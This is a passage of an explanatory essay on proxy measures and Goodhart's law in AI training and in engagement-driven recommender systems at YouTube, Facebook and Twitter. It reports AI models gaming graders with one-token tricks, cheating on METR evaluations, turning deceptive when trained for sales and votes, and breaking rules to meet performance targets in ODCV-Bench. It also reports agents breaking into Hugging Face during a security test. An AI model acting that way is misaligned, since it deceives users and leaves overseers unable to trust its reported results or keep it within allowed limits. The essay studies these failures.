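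A human contract also contains terms that nobody wrote down. If a company pays a worker for every box she moves and a vase stands in her way, she will walk around it, because she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will need a way to consult the norms people use to fill the gaps in a contract.

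Since 2018, language models have learned some of the unwritten norms of work from training on huge amounts of human writing. A current chatbot can explain why nobody should close a support ticket while the laptop is still broken. But explaining a norm is different from following it, and further training to maximise closed tickets would reward the chatbot for breaking this one.

### When the developers know what they want

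Sometimes the label is sound and the developers can also put a number on their priorities. Suppose doctors judge that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It seems natural to make each missed case count 99 times as much as a false alarm in the *loss function*, the formula that scores the program's errors in training.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training with a weighted loss can backfire. They trained one program on chest X-rays with the 99-to-1 weights and another without weights, then adjusted the second program's predictions. The second program did better even on the weighted loss, at every stage of training and in every run. They found the same pattern in a standard test of image recognition.

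Their explanation is that the program has two tasks, learning to tell X-rays apart and choosing what to report. The weights help with the second but can weaken the incentive for the first. If the true chance of pneumonia is q, the output that minimises a standard loss with these weights is 99q / (99q + 1 − q). A 10 per cent chance therefore gives an output of 92 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance gives 98 per cent. Because these outputs are nearly the same, learning to distinguish the two patients reduces the loss only slightly. Without weights, the best outputs are 10 and 30 per cent, and the doctors can apply their priorities afterwards by following up any patient whose chance is above 1 per cent.

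This result comes from two applications that sort images into categories. It concerns how to weight a good label, so it would not have helped the health systems that predicted cost. But it means that a developer who has measured the right thing can still lose accuracy by building her priorities into training in the obvious way.

### Why training favours tasks a program can check

Developers of language models now do much of their training with *verifiable rewards*, which a program computes by checking the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets +1.73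 and each wrong one −0.58, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all eight are wrong, the scores are all the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

During this training, the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Every answer in that competition is a whole number between 0 and 999, so a simple program can mark them. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge answers at this stage because it feared reward hacking.

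Here, too, developers rely on what institutions have already recorded. Schools and competitions had accumulated many thousands of problems with answer keys, and software companies had written tests for their own products. Nobody had built a comparable archive of, say, reliably graded advice for grieving friends.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A task suits training if people agree on what a good answer is, and if a check takes seconds, can run on many answers at once, has little noise and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. Managers want much the same qualities in a measure. Wei also noted that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key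 or a set of tests beforehand.

The claim about every solvable task is hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved task wasn't solvable. The claim about ease of training is more useful, and it supports Christiano's view that machine learning helps more with easily measured goals. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that people strongly preferred answers from the reasoning model o1-preview to those from the older GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

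A result from July 2025 suggests that machine learning does not always depend on easily scored goals. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. These problems require proofs several pages long, written in ordinary language, and former medallists marked the model's proofs by hand. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, said that this kind of progress meant going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. OpenAI did not publish the method, so outsiders could not tell how much training on problems with simple answers had contributed. Mathematicians also generally agree on whether a proof is correct, which makes proofs much easier to judge than most writing.

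### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from training to the whole economy. Economists used to distinguish routine work, which machines could take over, from non-routine work. Catalini and colleagues think the relevant distinction is now between measurable and non-measurable work, because "any task that can be reduced to a metric can be industrialized", however prestigious it is. They expect wages for measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing, and people to earn more by doing unmeasured work or by taking responsibility for what machines produce.

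Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper, but human time and attention limit how cheap verification can get. The gap between what machines can do and what people can check therefore widens. For example, if an AI agent rewrites 100 pages of the help desk's instructions a day and a technician can check 40, she verifies 40 per cent of them. If the agent rewrites 1,000 pages a day, she verifies 4 per cent.

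Catalini and colleagues argue that a company may still find it profitable to publish the unchecked pages, because it gets the benefit now and other people bear much of the risk. Measured activity rises while hidden faults build up. They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, because companies automate the junior work that used to give people experience, and senior staff turn their expertise into training data.

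These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, most importantly that verification stays expensive. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. That fits their theory, but developers also had enormous amounts of text, images and code to train on, which could explain the same pattern. Checking every item may also be unnecessary. An auditor can estimate the error rate among 1,000 pages quite well from a random sample of 40, although she may miss a single disastrous page.

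### Can AI graders make hard goals easy to measure?

This argument is much weaker if a machine can do the checking. Developers already use language models as graders, often with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A rubric for the help desk might require that a reply identify the right laptop, give the steps in order and include what the employee should do if those steps fail. An expert writes the criteria once, and the grader can then apply them to a million replies.

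There is good evidence that AI graders can approximate human judgement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and a person preferred the same one of two chatbot answers more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two people did. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, uses more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 doctors. Its AI grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

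Rubrics also work as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on rubric scores and another on a grader's single overall rating. The rubric-trained model scored up to roughly 30 per cent higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench. An AI grader also marks HealthBench against a rubric, so the experiment shows that training on rubrics improves rubric scores. It did not test whether patients would be better off.

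How much a grader's mistakes harm training depends on their pattern. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects a share n of good replies and wrongly accepts a share p of bad ones. On average, a good reply scores 1 − n − p more than a bad one. If both error rates are 10 per cent and the mistakes are random, the difference is 0.8, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. But if the grader accepts every reply of a certain kind, the model can learn to produce that kind.

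In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found such weaknesses in graders asked to compare replies with a correct answer. The graders often accepted a reply that was only a colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers greatly reduced the problem by training a grader on examples of these tricks, which they could do only because they had noticed them.

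Adding a second grader doesn't necessarily help. Two graders that each miss 10 per cent of bad replies will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they learned from similar data and miss the same replies. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence for this reason, though researchers would have to measure how much different models' blind spots overlap.

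Graders are most useful for goals that are hard to put into a formula but that an expert can recognise in an answer, such as a clear explanation. For these goals, Catalini and colleagues' bottleneck looks less severe than in their model, because an hour a doctor spends on a rubric helps grade far more answers than the doctor could mark in that hour. Graders help less with goals that take a long time to show results. A grader can judge in a second that the help desk's new instructions are clear, but it can't check how many laptops will break next winter. The company could train a model to predict that from early signs if it had recorded which laptops broke after earlier changes to the instructions.

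## What happens to a proxy when a machine optimises it harder?

Suppose the help desk's chatbot writes ten replies to the same complaint, and an AI grader scores them so that the company can send the best one. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an error. Assume that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reply picked at random then has an average quality of 0, while the highest-scoring of the ten has an average quality of about 1.09.

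If the chatbot writes 10,000 replies, the winner's average quality rises to 2.72, so searching harder still helps. But the winner's average score is 5.45, and half of that is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for this case, which is that the gain in score splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the error had a quarter of the variance of quality, four-fifths of the gain would be quality. This effect, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, leads the company to overrate its chatbot but doesn't make the chatbot worse.

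Strathern's wording of the law, that a target ceases to be a good measure, is half right here. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero among replies with higher and higher scores, so the scores are little help in picking the best of the top twenty replies. But the average quality of the top group keeps rising, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". When score and quality are both normally distributed and start out positively correlated, selecting harder for score never lowers average quality.

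### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose a different grader scores 999 replies in 1,000 perfectly accurately. The remaining reply contains a phrase that earns it an extremely high score, whatever its quality. If any candidate contains such a phrase, it will be selected.

| Replies compared | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's quality, normal error | Winner's quality, rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
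| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With ten or a hundred candidates, the second grader is clearly better. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one reply contains the phrase. With 10,000, this is practically certain, and the winner is no better than a reply picked at random. An auditor who checked 40 random replies beforehand would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

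An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how such errors affect a goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The errors follow a power law, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the goal's average value rises at first, then falls back to what it would be without selection.

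On the way down, the correlation among the top candidates became negative. This happened because, under a power law, an error that exceeds some level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. With the exponent in one of their examples, errors of at least 9 average 15, and errors of at least 10 average 16.7. Suppose candidates need a score of 10 to pass. A perfect candidate, with a quality of 1, needs an error of at least 9, so perfect candidates who pass average a score of 16. Worthless candidates need an error of at least 10, so fewer of them pass, but those who do average a higher score, 16.7.

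El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that, in this setting, selecting anything narrower than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive even if the measure has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal. By the same estimate, selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures depend on the goal having a ceiling. If a few replies can be hundreds of times as valuable as the rest, the goal has a heavy tail too, and the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the measure becomes an almost perfect guide under strict selection. In one example where the error's tail was heavier, harm began only once selection reached about the top one in four million. A company is unlikely to know whether exceptionally valuable replies are rarer than extreme scoring errors.

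Harder optimisation can do more harm when error and quality are connected, as they are when gaming takes time away from real work. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so raising the pass mark drives the goal to its minimum instead of back to its average. Doubling a high pass mark cuts the expected goal to a quarter in one version and to an eighth in another, where the error has a thinner tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

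They tested the idea on a toy program that adjusts what it shows a user, whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The measure underestimated the drift, but its correlation with the true goal was 0.8, which would satisfy most managers. Of 100,000 versions of the program, the best scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version with the highest measure scored 986 on the true goal. The simulation is far too simple to show how often this happens.

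### Do real graders have heavy tails?

When developers penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, they usually base the penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty protects against a flawed reward.

If the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, then in the theoretical analysis quality rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. But if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous average reward while hardly changing its behaviour. Suppose one absurd output scores a million points. A model that produces it once in 10,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 100 points per reply on average. Its KL divergence from the original model and its improvement in real quality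 both stay close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open *reward models*, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which reply a person would prefer. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 replies from a chatbot, and ran an automated search for inputs with extremely high rewards. The scores of the chatbot's replies looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The search found only modest rewards, on text that the chatbot would almost never write. Using the best of these inputs 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, while producing a larger KL divergence than picking the best of 60,000 replies.

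This is the most direct evidence against the alarming results, but it comes from small models, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors without proving them. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) still treat the harmful case, heavy-tailed errors, as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that human preferences have many aspects that no objective captures, so an objective can diverge from them in many ways. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, they want a limit on how hard developers optimise such systems. But they did not measure the tails, and uncertainty about a tail's shape is a weak reason to think it is heavy.

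Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward avoids the problem they describe. A pass-or-fail check on code is bounded, since nothing scores above 1. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that picking the best of many answers can keep helping even with heavy-tailed scores, provided the correct answers have the dominant tail.

Bounded checks fail in a different way. A check that works well on today's problems may be inadequate for harder ones, even if nobody has changed it. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and another 0.1 per cent are wrong but pass the tests. About 95 per cent of the passing attempts are then right. On a much harder problem, where only 0.01 per cent of attempts are right and 0.1 per cent are still wrong but pass, about 91 per cent of the passing attempts are wrong. Training would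 then mostly reinforce wrong attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also notes that false positives can become highly rewarding as training proceeds.

### When the measure leaves something out

The proxies discussed so far measure the whole goal with some error. Many others measure part of the goal accurately and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine optimises such a proxy as far as it can.

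In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the person's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine's objective rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. The machine may take any route, but it eventually maximises its objective.

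If the process settles down, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them is still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it a little and use the resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would improve its objective, so the process hadn't settled.

An example from the philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how much harm this can do. Let x be the help desk's speed at clearing tickets and y its work on preventing faults. Total value is x + y, and the desk's resources limit it to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The highest possible total is 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32. Suppose the desk starts with both at 3, for a total of 6, and a machine maximises x alone. If y can't go below 0, the desk ends with x = 4.25 and a total of 4.25. If y can fall to −10, say because neglected systems start to break one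 another, x rises only another 0.07, to 4.32, and the total falls to −5.68.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. It requires a condition called *compactness*, which means roughly that continuing to change the world in any direction eventually makes the result either impossible or worse than some chosen standard. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure compactness, given some technical conditions. When it holds, fully optimising any incomplete objective leaves utility below any given level, provided that some ignored attribute can fall far enough.

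Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that any actual attribute can fall far enough. If the desk starts at 2 and 2, for a total of 4, and y can't fall below 0, maximising speed neglects y completely but still raises the total to 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we rescale the desk's utility to run from 0 to 1 and keep the ranking of outcomes the same, compactness fails, although the machine does the same damage.

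He instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. A desk that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, since no amount of speed makes up for losing all prevention, but a desk that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. If the condition holds, full optimisation must eventually leave people worse off than when they started.

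This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because the earlier proof already takes the ignored attributes to their minimum. It is still useful in practice, because a manager can more easily judge whether she could tolerate losing the uncounted work entirely than whether a set is compact. Like the original theorem, it concerns the long run and can't be used to predict how soon the harm arrives.

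Both papers consider remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine does no such harm if it can hold every ignored attribute constant, which is difficult when nobody has a list of them. People can also keep updating the objective so that it always counts whatever currently matters most. This works if the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. Neth replies that these updates require people to measure the very things they adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. He prefers a looser rule in which people stop when things seem to be getting worse and then try a better proxy. But the harm may show up late, or something other than the proxy may have caused it.

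### How the scores of trained models rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a chatbot against those smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored it.

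They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n replies and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's parameters to raise the score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β for constants fitted to the data. The gold score followed

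R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The α term is the initial benefit, and the β term is the damage that gradually overtakes it. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at around the best of 1,400 replies and loses the whole gain at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to old data.

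Independent, normally distributed error alone would not have made the gold score fall, so the cause must have included either differently distributed errors or another kind of Goodhart failure. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak gold score. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise any faster. The KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though this may have depended on the training settings.

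*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to newer methods that train the chatbot directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The same reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for a known bias towards longer answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

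The larger change concerns the role of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and it supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

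According to this formula, once K exceeds log M, optimising harder stops helping and only more feedback helps. Feedback also has steeply diminishing returns. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues think training resembles the very simple task of choosing among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, which is close to the example of the ten replies. If they are right, cheaper computing can't make up for a shortage of good judgements. But all these experiments used a model in place of people, so the gold score was itself a proxy.

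### Language models with sales targets and performance indicators

Two experiments from 2025 gave language models the kinds of goals that institutions use. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University had models compete to sell products, win votes and attract social media engagement. Another model played the audience, taking on various personas and choosing between rival messages. El and Zou then trained two small open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the winning messages.

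In their main results, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

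The percentages are relative, so the largest may reflect a small starting figure. The audience was simulated, and may be easier or harder to mislead than real customers or voters. Still, the experiment isolates the mechanism well, because the training reinforced whatever succeeded with the audience and did not reward deception itself.

Miles Li and colleagues tested how AI models respond to pressure to meet a target, without training them further. Their ODCV-Bench, released in December 2025, contains 40 scenarios in which an AI agent has a multi-step job and a performance indicator to meet, but rules or safety constraints conflict with meeting it. One version of each scenario orders the agent to achieve the result, and another only gives it an incentive to do so. Across twelve models, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, and nine of the models fell between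 30 and 50 per cent. Models often judged the same actions unethical when asked about them separately.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3 Pro Preview the highest. Both were among the most capable models at the time, so the difference probably comes more from how their developers trained them than from ability. Newer models have since replaced both and may have quite different rates. The scenarios were also designed to tempt agents into breaking rules, so the rates don't show how often agents do so in ordinary work.

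Testers face a similar problem when a model games the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

A model's measured success rate depends on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 40 per cent if it counts as failure, and 50 per cent if the testers discard those attempts. A company deciding whether to rely on the model needs the 40 per cent figure, which measures how often the model does the job. But unless somebody reads the attempts, an automatic test will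 report 60 per cent, which measures how often the model satisfies the checker.

Such behaviour can affect systems outside the test, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### How machine gaming differs from human gaming

A machine can search far more widely than one person. Gao and colleagues compared up to 60,000 replies to a single prompt, while the head of a help desk might compare six templates. But a large organisation has thousands of people looking for shortcuts, and some of them invent ones that a chatbot would rarely try, such as the fake email addresses at Wells Fargo. None of these experiments gave people and models the same target, so they don't show how much wider the machine's search is in practice.

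Speed matters because the remedies depend on somebody noticing the harm in time. A program can generate and score replies far faster than any technician, but correction may still be able to keep up. Chicago's school system took years to retest its suspicious classrooms, whereas developers can retest a model the same afternoon if they know what to test for.

The clearest difference between human and machine gaming is that every copy of a trained chatbot has the same parameters, so a trick it has learned is available in every conversation at once. Human gaming has to spread from person to person, and each of them might object. A whistleblower in New York was able to record spoken orders, but training passes on a habit without any. But a single correction can also reach every copy, and developers can search a chatbot's logs more easily than anyone can search a police station's conversations.

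Evidence about restraint in people and machines is the hardest to compare. Few Chicago classrooms showed signs of cheating, while most of the models in ODCV-Bench committed serious violations in at least 30 per cent of runs. But the classrooms were an ordinary sample, whereas the ODCV-Bench scenarios were designed to tempt the models and were not tested on people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast people's unwritten norms with a machine's reward, but they argue from law and economics and do not measure the difference. The lowest violation rate in ODCV-Bench suggests that a model can resist this kind of pressure nearly all the time.

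Extra effort seems to have put off some Chicago teachers, but it discourages a trained model only if its developers penalise extra steps in the reward.

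## What happened when companies set algorithms to raise engagement?

Video sites and social networks have probably combined corporate targets with machine search for longer than any other kind of company. They rely on *recommender systems*, programs that choose which videos or posts each user sees and in what order. Most of these companies depend on advertising revenue, so they have usually set the programs to raise *engagement*, recorded use of a product such as clicks, time spent, replies or daily returns.

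A target affects what users see in two ways. First, the recommender predicts how a user will respond to each available post and puts the most promising ones at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting a tweet, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Second, engineers keep changing the recommender, and they try out changes in an *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. They generally keep changes that raise the chosen measure.

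These tests are valuable because people are bad at guessing what will work. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measures they were meant to improve. They also quote an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009 and changed its business after about a tenth of them. By the time Christiano wrote in 2019 that machine learning would let people try a huge number of strategies, internet companies had been doing something similar for a decade, though engineers came up with most of the ideas.

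### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, and video makers learned to get clicks with misleading or suggestive thumbnails. In September 2011 Cristos Goodrow, who had joined YouTube that year, proposed a different measure in an email to its leaders: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." The blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* takes the email from *Measure What Matters*, a 2018 management book by the investor John Doerr. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search results some months later. It announced that the early result was "less clicking, more watching".

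In a post for video makers, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole visit, including whatever they watched afterwards. It took extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. Watch time was a better proxy for enjoyment than clicks, because people may click on a video just for its thumbnail but won't watch for twenty minutes unless they find it at least tolerable. Watch time also suited the business. TechNewsWorld reports that YouTube had concluded it could show more advertisements if people watched more.

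In autumn 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his lieutenants set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the existing figure. According to The Information, they told employees that this goal would matter more than other metrics, including revenue. Susan Wojcicki took over in 2014 and kept the goal. Bergen's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* quotes her explanation in Doerr's book that "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people".

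YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. In the final stretch, the team made 150 changes that each raised watch time by 0.2 per cent, according to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's account. Together, these would add about 35 per cent. A change of 0.2 per cent is too small to notice by using the site, so the engineers presumably found these improvements by running experiments on very large groups of users and judging the results by watch time. By 2019, recommended videos accounted for about 700 million of the billion daily hours, according to WBUR (2019).

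Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube used engagement metrics as targets for most of its decisions, including how it paid staff and built the recommender. An engineer who doubted that more viewing was always good would therefore have been questioning both the recommender's objective and the basis for her colleagues' pay.

Some YouTube employees warned about extreme and misleading videos, but executives were unable or unwilling to act because they were too focused on engagement, according to a 2019 Bloomberg investigation based on conversations with more than 20 current and recent staff. The usual response to such warnings was "Don't rock the boat", according to the Daily Herald, which reprinted the investigation. One employee proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules. Managers rejected the idea but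 adopted it years later, according to The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement*. After a video on the trending page claimed that victims of the Parkland school shooting were actors, managers also rejected a proposal to restrict the page to trusted news sources.

A YouTube spokesperson replied that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform", according to MediaWell's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well*. Even if that is true, the problem could still be large, since 1 per cent of a billion hours a day is ten million hours. The employees, who were mostly anonymous, could describe how managers treated warnings, but not how much harmful viewing the target had caused.

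By then YouTube had begun to change its measure. In 2016 it redirected the recommender towards "satisfaction", which it estimated from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. It later began to track "quality watch time", although in April 2019 it was still working out what "quality" meant. One difficulty, Bergen and Shaw explain, is that loyal viewers give glowing ratings to whatever they already like. The five latest videos on a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Surveys can show whether viewers regret the time they spent, which watch time can't, but they don't reach the people those viewers may go on to harass.

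### Facebook's points for interaction

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. That December, the company drew up a plan to rank its News Feed by a new score for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the Texas broadcaster KVIA reports.

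Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. Product managers' goal would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected time on the site to fall, and it did. But the documents show that the company also wanted to reverse the decline in comments and posts. An employee combined the two motives in an internal training video, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

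A like was worth one point in the score. A reaction such as an angry or loving emoji was worth five, as was a reshare without text, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected. Suppose a family photo gets 200 likes and ten warm comments, while a post insulting a politician gets 20 likes, 60 angry emojis and 40 furious comments. Before any multipliers, the photo scores 500 and the insult 1,520.

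The recommender also ranked posts higher if it predicted that they would collect comments and shares as they passed from one stranger to another. Staff called this engagement "downstream MSI". Company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Facebook's program could choose only among existing posts, but publishers and political parties widened that choice by watching which of their posts spread and producing more like them. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative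 posts had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the new algorithm. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the site.

All of these critics had their own reasons to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Some combative publishers also lost traffic, including the right-wing site Breitbart, which lost 46 per cent, because the change favoured friends over publishers in general. Facebook's own tests are better evidence, since the company changed one part of the algorithm and measured the result. When it reduced the role of downstream MSI for civic and health information, less false content spread.

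Facebook made that change for those two subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He was judging a proposed fix to the score by how it would affect that score. He may have confused the score with the goal it stood for, which would be surrogation, or he may have understood the difference and wanted the engagement.

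Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

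### An audit of Twitter's feed

Users choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may reflect their choices. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to separate the effect of the algorithm from those choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance.

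The tweets that the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the opposing political side than the most recent tweets, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. They left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. Most of these effects were modest, but the effect on anger was larger, especially among political tweets. The table shows these differences in standard deviations.

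| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with tweets in chronological order. Yet users in the audit liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall, and liked its political choices less. For politics, people's behaviour was a poor guide to what they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because companies select algorithms that bring people back. Readers did feel a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

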